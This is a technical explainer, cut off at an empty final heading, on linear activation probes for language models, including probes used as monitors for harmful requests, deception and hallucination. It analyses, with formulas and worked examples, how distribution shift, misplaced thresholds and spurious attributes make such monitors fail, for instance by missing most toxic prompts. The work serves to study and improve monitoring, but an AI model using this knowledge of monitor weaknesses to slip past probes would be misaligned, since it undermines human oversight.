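# Predicting when mean-difference activation probes fail under distribution shift

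## What a mean-difference probe is and how data can shift

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text, called activations, to estimate whether the text has some property, such as being true or making a harmful request. Probes take little compute to fit and run, and Google has added them to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The simplest linear probe is the mean-difference probe, which scores each new text by where its activations fall along the line joining two averages, one for texts with the property and one for texts without it.

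People fit a probe on texts from a source distribution and then use it on texts from a target distribution. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Probes that work almost perfectly on source data sometimes fail badly on target data.

### Activations and scores

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Here, an activation is the value of that vector after a chosen layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examined four base models whose activations have 3,584 to 5,120 numbers.

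A text has many tokens and the probe needs one verdict, so somebody has to decide how to combine them. This step is token pooling. Many studies take the activation at the last token; Tsatsos averages the last eight; others score every token and keep the highest score. The choice is not innocent. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted directions at the last token and then applied them to every token, keeping the maximum. Detection got worse for both concepts they tested in all three models, by 0.04 to 0.10 on the AUROC scale explained below. Earlier tokens have their own class averages and their own spread, so this is already a small distribution shift, and it happens inside a single text. The layer mattered less: from three eighths of the depth upward, the best direction's AUROC varied by at most 0.04. (Their best directions were covariance-adjusted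 ones, not plain mean differences.)

A linear probe computes a score *w·x* + *b* from an activation *x* by multiplying each coordinate of *x* by the matching coordinate of a direction *w*, adding up the products and adding a constant *b*. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe classifies the text as positive. Moving *x* at right angles to *w* doesn't change the score. The probe reduces the several thousand numbers in *x* to one, and *w* determines which differences between texts affect that number.

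### Three directions for the same data

The recipe for a mean-difference probe has five steps.

1. Collect labelled texts from both classes, run the model on them, and record one activation per text at one layer.
2. Average the activations within each class. Call the averages μ₁ (positives) and μ₀ (negatives).
3. Subtract: *w* = μ₁ − μ₀.
4. Project each new activation onto that direction by computing *w·x*.
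5. Set a threshold. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, put it midway between the scores of the two class averages, which is the natural default.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this mass-mean probing; "difference-of-means" and "DiffMean" are other names for the same thing.

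Nothing in the recipe takes account of how widely the examples of one class scatter around their average. The Fisher direction does:

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary together among examples of the same class. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot. If the two classes are Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, no other score, linear or nonlinear, ranks examples better. If the clouds are also round, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the Fisher direction is the same as the mean-difference direction.

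A logistic probe has no closed formula. It searches for the direction and constant that minimise a loss over the training examples, with labels *y* of +1 and −1:

minimise over *w*, *b*: Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w·x*ᵢ + *b*)))

usually with a penalty on the length of *w* (the Σ in this line is an ordinary sum). For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, logistic regression arrives at the Fisher direction. Probing rarely resembles that case. With fewer examples than dimensions the classes are normally separable, and as Sadeghi and Becker point out, a logistic probe then drifts toward the maximum-margin direction as its penalty weakens, that is, toward the boundary that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest examples. Results about logistic probes therefore bear on mean-difference probes only in part.

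A small example shows how much the three can differ. Take two positive activations, (5, 5) and (3, 1), and two negative ones, (0, 2) and (0, 0). The class averages are (4, 3) and (0, 1), so the mean difference is (4, 2). Along this direction, the class averages score 22 and 2, so the midpoint threshold is 12. The activation (3, 1) scores 4×3 + 2×1 = 14. For the Fisher direction, the within-class covariance has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5), and its inverse has rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1). Multiplying the inverse by (4, 2) gives (16, −6), which is the same direction as (8, −3).

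| Activation | Class | Mean-difference score | Fisher score, using (8, −3) | Mean-difference score after every activation moves by (−4, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | positive | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| (3, 1) | positive | 14 | 21 | −6 |
| (0, 2) | negative | 4 | −6 | −16 |
| (0, 0) | negative | 0 | 0 | −20 |

On the mean-difference score, the two positives are 16 apart and the class averages are 20 apart. On the Fisher score, the positives are 4 apart and the class averages are 26 apart. The Fisher direction is tilted away from the line along which the positives happen to scatter. A logistic probe whose penalty shrinks toward zero would converge to another direction, (1, 0), because the widest strip separating the classes is vertical.

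All three directions classify the four points perfectly, so accuracy on the source data gives no reason to prefer one, though new data can. If later texts raise every activation by one unit on the second coordinate, the mean-difference score rises by 2, the Fisher score falls by 3 and the logistic score does not change.

Marks and Tegmark argue for the mean difference in such cases. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, the two directions are not at right angles, and the feature varies independently of truth. Logistic regression will tilt its direction away from truth to reduce interference from the other feature, while subtracting the class averages recovers the truth direction. They apply the covariance correction only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is sensible because the correction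 is fitted to the scatter of the training data. However, their argument for the mean difference assumes that the unrelated feature is equally common in both classes.

### Ranking well and classifying badly

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold.

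Adding a constant to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can change accuracy, because accuracy depends on a threshold. In the last column of the table, every activation has moved by (−4, −2), as might happen if new prompts arrive in a different format. Each positive still scores higher than each negative, so AUROC is still 1. But all four scores are now below the threshold of 12, so the probe labels every example negative and its accuracy is 50%.

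Something similar happens with real models. Tsatsos fitted logistic probes for unsafe requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, because the toxic OR-Bench prompts received lower scores. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately, with AUROC falling from about 0.9 to between 0.67 and 0.84. A probe with that AUROC is still of some use, but not as a monitor with a threshold that misses two thirds or more of the toxic prompts.

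Mishra and colleagues fitted logistic probes to detect wrong answers to medical questions. On text in the training style, the fixed cutoff of 0.5 did little harm, with accuracy averaging 70.3% compared with 73.3% at the best available cutoff. But across four writing styles, the best cutoff for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. Although these figures come from logistic probes, the mechanism applies equally to mean-difference probes, because their midpoint threshold depends on two source averages that the target data may not share.

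A misplaced threshold is the much milder of the two failures because the threshold is a single number, and a modest set of labelled target examples is enough to reset it. If the target classes overlap along the probe's direction, no threshold can separate them.

### Covariate shift, prior shift and changed labels

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of input *x* and label *y* has changed. This distribution factors as p(*x*)p(*y*|*x*) or as p(*y*)p(*x*|*y*). In the scheme from *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), each basic kind of shift changes one factor and keeps the other fixed.

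Covariate shift changes p(*x*) but not p(*y*|*x*). The inputs look different, but any given input would get the same label as before. Mishra and colleagues built a nearly pure case by having a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, with their right and wrong answers, as textbook prose, patient questions, clinical shorthand and internet slang. The rewriting changes the wording a great deal but not which answers are correct. A medical assistant's monitor fitted on textbook prose will be run on text in all of these styles.

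Prior shift changes p(*y*) but leaves p(*x*|*y*) the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a study has equal numbers of healthy and infected people but its results are applied to the general population. For a language model, suppose an operator fits a probe on equal numbers of malicious and ordinary requests, then runs it on traffic in which one request in 10,000 is malicious. If each kind of request looks the same as before, AUROC doesn't change, and the probe flags the same share of each kind. But if it flags 1% of ordinary requests, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false.

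The relation between input and label, p(*y*|*x*), can also change, which is called concept shift. If an AI company tightens its usage policy so that questions about picking locks count as violations, the labels change even though the prompts do not. Combining benchmarks can change what the labels mean without anyone noticing. XSTest labels a prompt "unsafe" if a well-calibrated model should refuse it, whereas OR-Bench labels a prompt "toxic" if its own moderation process judges it so, and the two may disagree on borderline cases. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that no method is robust to arbitrary changes of this sort. The source data cannot reveal such changes, so handling them requires new labels.

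Actual shifts are usually mixtures, and the definitions can overlap. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a prior shift also satisfies the definition of covariate shift when the input fully determines the label. Covariate shift leaves the correct label for each input unchanged, so it would not affect an ideal classifier. It can still harm a linear probe, which reduces the whole activation to one score that many different activations share. If the target data contain a different mixture of those activations, the probability of a positive given the score can change even though the probability given the full activation has not. A pure covariate shift in the text may therefore not be a covariate shift in the score.

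### Why use the mean difference at all

The method is practical because it needs only two averages and a subtraction, with no optimiser or tuning, and works with little data. The same vector, *w*, can also be used for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activations during generation to push the output toward the property.

The best-known evidence for the mean-difference probe comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. In detection, the mean difference had the highest average AUROC at 0.942, followed by a logistic probe at 0.940 and the paper's own method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, at 0.938. The differences among these three were not statistically significant.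 Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features without labels, scored 0.695. In steering, the mean difference scored 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2, better than the logistic probe's 0.098 but far below the 0.894 achieved by prompting the model.

The detection result deserves some caution because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on the same task, so most of the concepts were recognisable from vocabulary alone. AxBench also did not include the Fisher direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested a version of it, with a stabilising term added to the covariance, on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The mean difference reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89, while the best adjusted direction reached 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was better for steering, at least on truthfulness. With the side effects on unrelated text held equal, the best detector changed the model's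 preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. The mean difference can therefore be used for both detection and steering, but it may detect rather poorly.

The class averages still matter. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied hallucination detection in three models of about 7 billion parameters, using paired examples. They found that removing the mean-difference direction from the activations reduced detection to chance. A regularised form of the Fisher method closed about 73% of the gap between a one-dimensional classifier and one that used every dimension. It seems that the classes differ mostly in their averages, and that the covariance matters for separating that difference from other variation.

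Each of these comparisons drew its training and test examples from much the same source, though AxBench's harder negative examples are a partial exception. None of them settles which properties of the target data determine whether a direction fitted on source data will work there.

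## How changed means and covariance affect the probe

When a probe's scores are roughly normal within each class, the target mean difference δₜ and the target within-class covariance Σₜ determine how well a given direction ranks new texts. The subscript t marks the target distribution and s marks the source, so the mean-difference probe is δₛ. Estimating δₜ requires labeled target data.

### The transfer formula

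Take any direction *w*, draw one positive and one negative text at random from the target distribution, and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. AUROC is the probability that the result is above zero. On average the result is *w*·δₜ. The positive's score has variance *w*ᵀΣ₁*w* and the negative's has variance *w*ᵀΣ₀*w*, where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariances of the two target classes. The draws are independent, so the variances add. If Σₜ is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₀, their sum is 2*w*ᵀΣₜ*w*. The difference of two normal scores is itself normal, which gives

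AUROC = Φ( *w*·δₜ / √(2 *w*ᵀΣₜ*w*) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Without the 2, the fraction is the signal-to-noise ratio: the gap between the two classes' mean scores, measured in within-class standard deviations. A ratio of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, a ratio of 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. A negative ratio means a reversed ranking. The result is an old one from signal detection theory, and Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove it in this form for probes.

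The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is a weaker assumption than normally distributed activations. A score is a sum of thousands of terms, and such sums tend to be close to normal even when the individual coordinates are not. Ying and colleagues checked this on three models and 24 datasets, using logistic probe directions. Skewness was within 0.5 of zero in 73% of cases, and excess kurtosis was within 1 of zero in 79%. Most of the very heavy tails came from one dataset of sycophantic lies.

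The formula can be checked for mean-difference probes using figures from Lee and colleagues. Their tests rejected normality for both classes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Along the mean difference, the class averages were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart, which the formula converts to AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87, the same range as the measured AUROCs. The scores were evidently close enough to normal for the formula to work, at least when training and test data came from the same source.

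Now put *w* = δₛ. If θ is the angle between the two mean differences, and σ is the within-class standard deviation of target activations along δₛ, then

signal-to-noise ratio = |δₜ| cos θ / σ

A mean-difference probe can therefore fail in two ways. In the first, the source and target mean differences point in different directions. If they are 60° apart, the ratio is half what it would be if they were parallel, so an AUROC of 0.92 drops to 0.76. At 90° the probe is at chance, and beyond that it tends to rank negatives above positives. Lee and colleagues report that the mean differences of their hallucination datasets were orthogonal, so the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.5 for a mean-difference probe trained on one and tested on another. The ratio also falls if the target classes lie closer together, as when the new lies are subtler than the old ones.

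The probe can also fail because target texts of the same class vary a lot along δₛ. Doubling σ lowers the AUROC exactly as much as rotating the mean difference by 60°, so the AUROC alone cannot show which of the two happened. Fixing a wrong mean difference requires new labelled data, whereas an estimate of the covariance can often correct a direction that picks up too much noise.

The formula for the mean-difference probe contains neither the source covariance nor a displacement common to both classes. Such a displacement cancels in δₜ, so it affects only the threshold.

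### The best direction when the covariance is known

Suppose somebody did know δₜ and Σₜ. To find the best direction, substitute *u* = Σₜ^½ *w*. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes

*u*·(Σₜ^−½ δₜ) / |*u*|

which is the length of the fixed vector Σₜ^−½ δₜ times the cosine of its angle with *u*. The cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when the two vectors are parallel. That happens when *w* is a multiple of Σₜ⁻¹δₜ, the Fisher direction of the target data. The highest possible ratio is √(δₜᵀΣₜ⁻¹δₜ).

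This optimum is for the target distribution, but the Fisher direction available in practice is the source one, Σₛ⁻¹δₛ. Using it on new data assumes that both the means and the covariance have carried over, though strictly only their combination needs to. Using the mean difference assumes only that the means have carried over, but it does not correct for the target's noise along δₛ.

These results hold even when the two classes have different covariances. The formula uses the unweighted average of Σ₁ and Σ₀, however rare the positives are, because AUROC compares one text from each class. The Fisher direction built from that average is still the best linear direction for AUROC. But when the covariances differ, a nonlinear score can do better, because the optimal score for Gaussian classes then includes squares and products of the coordinates.

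Unequal covariances also make AUROC a poorer guide to performance at a given threshold. If the classes' mean scores are 2 apart and their variances average 1, AUROC is 0.92. Suppose the threshold is set to give false alarms on 1% of negatives. The probe then catches 37% of positives if both variances are 1, 74% if the negatives have variance 0.25 and the positives 1.75, and fewer than 2% if those variances are swapped. A shift that widens the spread of scores for ordinary traffic and narrows it for positives could therefore disable a monitor without changing its AUROC.

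### Directions between the two

The mean difference and the Fisher direction are the ends of a single family:

*w*(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is positive. In coordinates where Σ is diagonal, each component of δ is divided by its variance plus λ. Components with variance far above λ shrink relative to the others, while those with variance far below λ are all divided by roughly λ. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. As λ falls to zero, it approaches the Fisher direction, provided Σ has an inverse.

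With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse. As λ approaches zero, the probe direction then approaches the part of δ orthogonal to all the within-class variation in the training set. Along that direction, all training positives get one score and all training negatives get another. This separates the training set perfectly but is little evidence of how the probe will do on new texts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore searched over λ, expressing it as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. Such a unit is needed because τ was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. For both concepts in all three models, AUROC on held-out texts peaked at λ between roughly 0.3τ and 3τ. At these values, the direction's cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, so a moderate correction changes the direction substantially.

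Those figures are for held-out texts from the source distribution. How much the correction helps after a shift depends on how the covariance changes, as a two-dimensional example shows.

### Example A: a correlation that reverses

Let δ = (2, 0) in both distributions, so the class means differ only in the first coordinate. Both coordinates have a within-class variance of 1, and their correlation in the source is 0.8. For example, formal wording might raise both coordinates, whatever the class of the text.

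The mean-difference direction is (1, 0) up to scale, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. The Fisher direction, (1, −0.8), subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate, which removes most of the noise that the two coordinates share. The class averages are still 2 apart along this direction, but the variance falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises to 3.33 and the AUROC to 0.99.

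If the correlation in the target is ρ, the Fisher score has variance 1.64 − 1.6ρ, and the mean-difference score still has variance 1. The table gives the resulting AUROCs, along with those of the intermediate direction at λ = 1, which is the value of τ in this example.

| Correlation in the target | Mean difference | Source direction with λ = 1 | Source Fisher direction | Fisher direction refitted on target data |
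|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no shift) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| −0.8 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The source Fisher direction and the mean difference perform equally well at ρ = 0.4, half the source correlation. The halfway point is the same for any source correlation *r* in this set-up, because the Fisher score has variance 1 + *r*² − 2*r*ρ, which equals 1 when ρ = *r*/2. The correlation can therefore weaken by up to half before the Fisher correction makes the probe worse than the mean difference. The intermediate direction is about 0.01 worse than the Fisher direction at source but loses less when the correlation reverses.

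The example favors the mean-difference probe because the reversal does not change the variance along δ. If the first coordinate's variance rose to 4 in the target, the probe's performance would fall to 0.76.

### Example B: a noisy coordinate and no shift at all

Suppose the class means differ by δ = (1, 1), and the coordinates are uncorrelated with within-class variances of 100 and 0.1. The source and target distributions are identical. Along the mean-difference direction (1, 1), the class averages are 2 apart and the within-class standard deviation is about 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.2 and the AUROC is about 0.56. The Fisher direction divides each component of δ by its variance, giving (0.01, 10). This gives the first coordinate very little weight and raises the AUROC to 0.99.

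A probe that does poorly on new data may therefore have been poor from the start, so a poor result alone is not evidence of a shift. The first thing to check is the probe's AUROC on held-out source data. Sadeghi and Becker report something close to example B in their Gemma model, whose mean difference contains a large component that helps neither detection nor steering.

The choice of λ matters here too. The direction scores 0.98 with λ = 1 but only 0.61 with λ = τ, which is about 50. When one of only two coordinates is very noisy, it raises the average variance so much that λ is far larger than the useful coordinate's variance. In a space of several thousand dimensions, one such coordinate has far less effect on the average.

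Dividing each coordinate by its within-class standard deviation would fix the mean difference in example B. After the division, δ is about (0.1, 3.2) and the clouds are round, so the mean difference and the Fisher direction coincide. The division does not change the Fisher scores, and neither does any other invertible linear map. If an invertible matrix A maps every activation *x* to A*x*, the mean difference becomes Aδ and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so the new Fisher direction is (Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹δ. Its dot product with A*x* is (Σ⁻¹δ)·*x*, which is the old score. The mean-difference score becomes δᵀAᵀA*x*, which ranks activations differently unless A only rotates the space or stretches it equally in all directions.

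The mean-difference probe therefore depends on the choice of units, so studies that standardise activations first test a slightly different probe from studies that do not. Any λ above zero also brings back some of this dependence on units. Standardising each coordinate separately cannot remove correlations between coordinates, and in example A it would change nothing. Lee and colleagues standardised their features before fitting, and the mean difference still averaged only 0.834, against 0.920 for a Fisher direction with a stabilised covariance estimate and 0.952 for a penalised logistic probe.

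Full whitening, which removes all correlations by transforming the data to have an identity covariance matrix, made their logistic probe much worse, at 0.790. They attribute this to noise because, with few examples and about 4,000 dimensions, whitening magnifies directions with little variance and little signal.

### Nuisance features at an angle to the concept

Example A has a geometric reading that connects it to Marks and Tegmark's case for the mean difference. Suppose each activation has the form

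*x* = *t c* + *f g* + noise

where *t* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, *c* is the direction in which the model represents truth, *f* is the strength of an unrelated feature, and *g* is that feature's direction, of length 1. The feature has variance *v*, averages zero in both classes, and varies independently of truth. The remaining noise has variance σ² in every direction.

The feature averages out within each class, so the mean difference is 2*c*, the truth direction itself. The within-class covariance is σ²I + *v gg*ᵀ, and inverting it gives a Fisher direction proportional to

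*c* − [*v* / (σ² + *v*)] (*c·g*) *g*

The Fisher direction is *c* with some of its component along *g* removed. If the feature varies much more than the noise, the direction is almost orthogonal to *g*. If *c* and *g* are already orthogonal, there is nothing to remove. Logistic probes tilt away from *g* for the same reason.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) confirms the effect in a small simulation, where the concept shifts activations along the first axis and stretched, rotated Gaussian variation is added. Logistic regression reduces the variance of its scores by tilting its direction away from that axis, while a direction computed from how activations vary with the label stays on it.

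This is a sound argument about which method recovers the truth direction. It doesn't settle which classifies better after a shift, because the tilt makes the Fisher score less sensitive to *f*. Suppose that *v* is nine times σ² and that all target texts, true and false, have a higher *f* than before. Per unit of *f*, the mean-difference score moves by *c·g*. The Fisher score, scaled as above, moves by a tenth of that, so its original threshold works much better after the shift.

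The tilt hurts performance when the target noise lies mainly along a direction the probe has turned toward. In example A, the source noise runs mostly along (1, 1), so the Fisher direction turns away from it to (1, −0.8). The target noise then runs mostly along (1, −1), close to the probe's new direction.

Results from Mishra and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They trained logistic and mean-difference probes on textbook prose and tested both on the rewritten questions. The two had similar AUROCs on most writing styles. On clinical shorthand, the style furthest from textbook prose, the mean-difference probe had the higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.070 on average. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the logistic probe had adapted too closely to the textbook data. A changed covariance could produce that pattern, but so could estimation error in the logistic weights. Comparing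 the covariances of the two styles along both probe directions would help to separate these explanations.

### Patterns and filters

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) draw the same distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call the weights that extract a signal from the recordings a filter, and the way the signal shows up across the recordings a pattern. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The signal appears only in the first channel, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter (1, −1) recovers the signal perfectly by subtracting the heartbeat.

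For a single score, the pattern that belongs to a filter *w* is proportional to Σₓ*w*, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data with the classes mixed together. If π is the share of positives, then Σₓ = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ. Multiplying this by the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ gives

(1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ

which is a multiple of δ. The pattern of the Fisher filter is therefore the mean difference. A post by the research group EleutherAI on erasing concepts from activations arrives at the same vector by another route, proving that the covariance between the activations and a 0/1 label equals π(1 − π)δ. A mean-difference probe, in these terms, is a pattern that people use as if it were a filter.

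The distinction also explains why Lee and colleagues could reduce detection to chance by removing the mean-difference direction, even though that direction alone was a mediocre detector. Removing it makes the class means equal, so every linear score has the same average for both classes. When the direction is present, other directions still help because they carry noise that a filter can subtract.

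Patterns are more stable than filters when the noise changes. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples on 64 channels, each with a different random noise covariance. The patterns they recovered correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99. Logistic filters correlated with it at 0.44 without a penalty and at 0.65 or 0.76 with one, and their weights varied much more between datasets. Probably the best statistical reason to expect a mean difference to carry over to new data is that it describes how the property changes the activations and leaves out the noise. But a stable direction doesn't guarantee stable performance, because the target noise along δₛ still affects the AUROC and ruins it in example B.

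Haufe and colleagues also suggest keeping the old pattern and using the covariance of the new data to build a new filter from it. For a probe, this means using Σₓ⁻¹δₛ, with Σₓ estimated from target texts. No target labels are needed, because Σₓ is computed without class labels. If the mean difference has kept its direction, the result is parallel to the target's own Fisher direction. In example A, this restores the AUROC to 0.99 after the correlation reverses. Estimating such a large matrix requires many target texts or a sensible λ.

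The method cannot correct a mean difference that is already wrong. Haufe and colleagues note that when two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern of one also shows the other. A mean difference likewise also reflects any attribute that is more common in one class.

### The worst-case theorem

The mean difference also has a formal optimality result to its name, though it concerns editing activations. Writing for EleutherAI, Nora Belrose considers someone who wants to strengthen a concept in a model by adding a vector *u* of length 1 to its activations. The editor has labelled examples but doesn't know the model's own direction β for the concept. The labels may be noisy, or may describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

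- The model's concept corresponds to a linear predictor, β·*x* + α.
- The predictor is admissible, meaning that its expected loss on the editor's labels is lower than that of the best constant guess.
- The loss is convex, never rises with the score for positives, and never falls with it for negatives. The usual logistic loss and the support-vector machine's hinge loss both qualify.

Belrose first proves that every admissible β has a positive inner product with δ. Otherwise, the positives' average score would be no higher than the negatives'. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the scores in each class with their average cannot raise a convex loss, so a constant guess would then do at least as well as β. Conversely, any β with a positive inner product becomes admissible with a suitable scale and offset.

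The main theorem follows by splitting β into a part along δ, which is always positive, and a part perpendicular to δ, which could have any size and either sign. If *u* has any component perpendicular to δ, then for some admissible β the edit moves the concept arbitrarily far in the wrong direction. Only *u* = δ/|δ| rules this out, so it has the best worst case. It guarantees that the edit moves the concept in the right direction, but not by any minimum amount, because the part of β along δ may be arbitrarily small.

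Applied to target data, the first two results have implications for classification. They imply that a source direction *w* can beat a constant guess on the target, after its scale and offset are refitted, exactly when *w*·δₜ > 0. For a mean-difference probe, this means that the source and target mean differences must be less than 90° apart. This condition agrees with the transfer formula and does not require normal scores. However, it is a very weak condition, and example B meets it with an AUROC of only 0.56.

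The main theorem doesn't help predict the effect of distribution shift, because it varies the unknown β while the data stay fixed, whereas a probe's user applies a fixed direction to changing data. Belrose notes that earlier experiments found mean-difference read-outs robust to distribution shift, but leaves the explanation to future work.

The transfer formula does give a worst-case result for classification, under different assumptions. Suppose that δₜ = δₛ, and that the target variance along any unit vector exceeds the source variance by at most λ. The largest possible variance of the score of *w* is then *w*ᵀ(Σₛ + λI)*w*. By the argument that produced the Fisher direction, (Σₛ + λI)⁻¹δₛ has the best worst-case AUROC, and it is a member of the regularised family. So λ can be read as the amount of extra noise one wants to guard against. As λ grows, the best direction approaches the mean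 difference, which is the choice for someone who trusts the class means completely and the covariance not at all. The result depends mainly on the assumption that δ is the same in the source and the target.

### Covariate shift can move the class means

It might seem that δ is safe under a strict covariate shift, which changes only the mix of inputs. It isn't. The average activation of the positives is

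μ₁ = ∫ *x* p(*y*=1|*x*) p(*x*) d*x* / ∫ p(*y*=1|*x*) p(*x*) d*x*

and p(*x*) appears in both integrals. Changing the mix of inputs changes the mix within each class, and so the class averages.

Suppose moderators flag insulting messages with probability 0.9 and other messages with probability 0.1, whether or not they are in capitals. The first coordinate of the activation is 1 for an insult and −1 otherwise. The second is 3 for capitals and −3 otherwise. Half of all messages are insults. In the source, 80% of the insults and 20% of the other messages are in capitals. In the target, 20% of the insults and 80% of the other messages are in capitals.

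A moderator is as likely to flag a given message in the source distribution as in the target, but δₛ is (1.6, 2.88) and δₜ is (1.6, −2.88). The mean-difference probe mostly detects capitals, so its AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.87 on the source and 0.39 on the target.

A logistic model does much better. In this example the log-odds of a flag are 2.2 times the first coordinate, so with enough data logistic regression finds the direction (1, 0) on either distribution and has an AUROC of 0.90 on both. (The source Fisher direction is also (1, 0), because at these four points the probability of a flag happens to be a linear function of the coordinates.)

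The general result goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces p(*y*|*x*) exactly, ordinary maximum likelihood on source data is asymptotically optimal for the target. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument. At each input *x*, the expected loss under any parameters equals the expected loss under the true ones plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true parameters therefore minimize the expected loss at every input, and so also minimize its average over any mix of inputs. The mean difference has no such guarantee because it estimates a property of p(*x*|*y*), which depends on the mix of inputs.

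With finite data, the shift can still increase the target loss. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, under maximum likelihood estimation, this loss scales as Tr(Iₜ Iₛ⁻¹)/*n*, up to logarithmic factors. *n* is the number of source examples, and the Fisher information matrices Iₛ and Iₜ measure how informative the source and target inputs are about each parameter. The trace is large when target texts vary along directions in which source texts hardly varied. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no other algorithm can achieve a better rate.

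Correct specification is a strong assumption for a linear probe, because it requires the log-odds of deception, for example, to be an exactly linear function of the activations at the chosen layer. For models too simple to fit the data everywhere, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target data. Shimodaira showed that the asymptotically optimal weight is the ratio of the target density to the source density at each input.

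Under strict covariate shift, the same weights would correct a mean difference, because the weighted source averages match the target class averages. In the example above, insults in capitals get a weight of ¼ and other insults a weight of 4, which turns δₛ into δₜ and brings the target AUROC back to 0.87. But density ratios are hard to estimate in several thousand dimensions, and reweighting can't make up for kinds of text that are missing from the source data.

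Penalised logistic probes fitted on few examples inherit Shimodaira's guarantee only loosely, and a mean-difference probe does not have it even with unlimited data.

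## How spurious attributes enter the class means

The positives and negatives in a training set usually differ in more than the property of interest. Deceptive answers may be longer than honest ones, and harmful requests may come from a different website than harmless ones. A mean difference picks up any such attribute, as it picked up capitals in the moderation example. The probe then relies on a correlation between that attribute and the property, which may not hold in the target data.

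### The attribute decomposition

Consider an attribute that each text either has or lacks, such as multiple-choice formatting. Let *m* be the average activation of negatives that lack it. Suppose that being positive adds *c* to the average activation, and that having the attribute adds *v*, whichever class the text belongs to. If a share p₁ of the positives and a share p₀ of the negatives have the attribute, the class averages are

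μ₁ = *m* + *c* + p₁*v*

μ₀ = *m* + p₀*v*

and the source mean difference is

δₛ = *c* + (p₁ − p₀)*v*

Only the difference between the two frequencies matters. Multiple-choice formatting adds nothing to the mean difference if it appears in 90% of the examples in each class, but it adds a tenth of *v* if it appears in 10% of the positives and none of the negatives. Each additional attribute adds a term of the same form. For a graded attribute such as length, the average in each class replaces the frequency.

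Balancing an attribute across the classes removes it from the probe direction, though the attribute can still add noise to the scores. Marks and Tegmark did this when they generated false statements about which country a city is in. They drew each wrong country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements, so that statements ending in "China" were not disproportionately true.

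### When the link persists, vanishes or reverses

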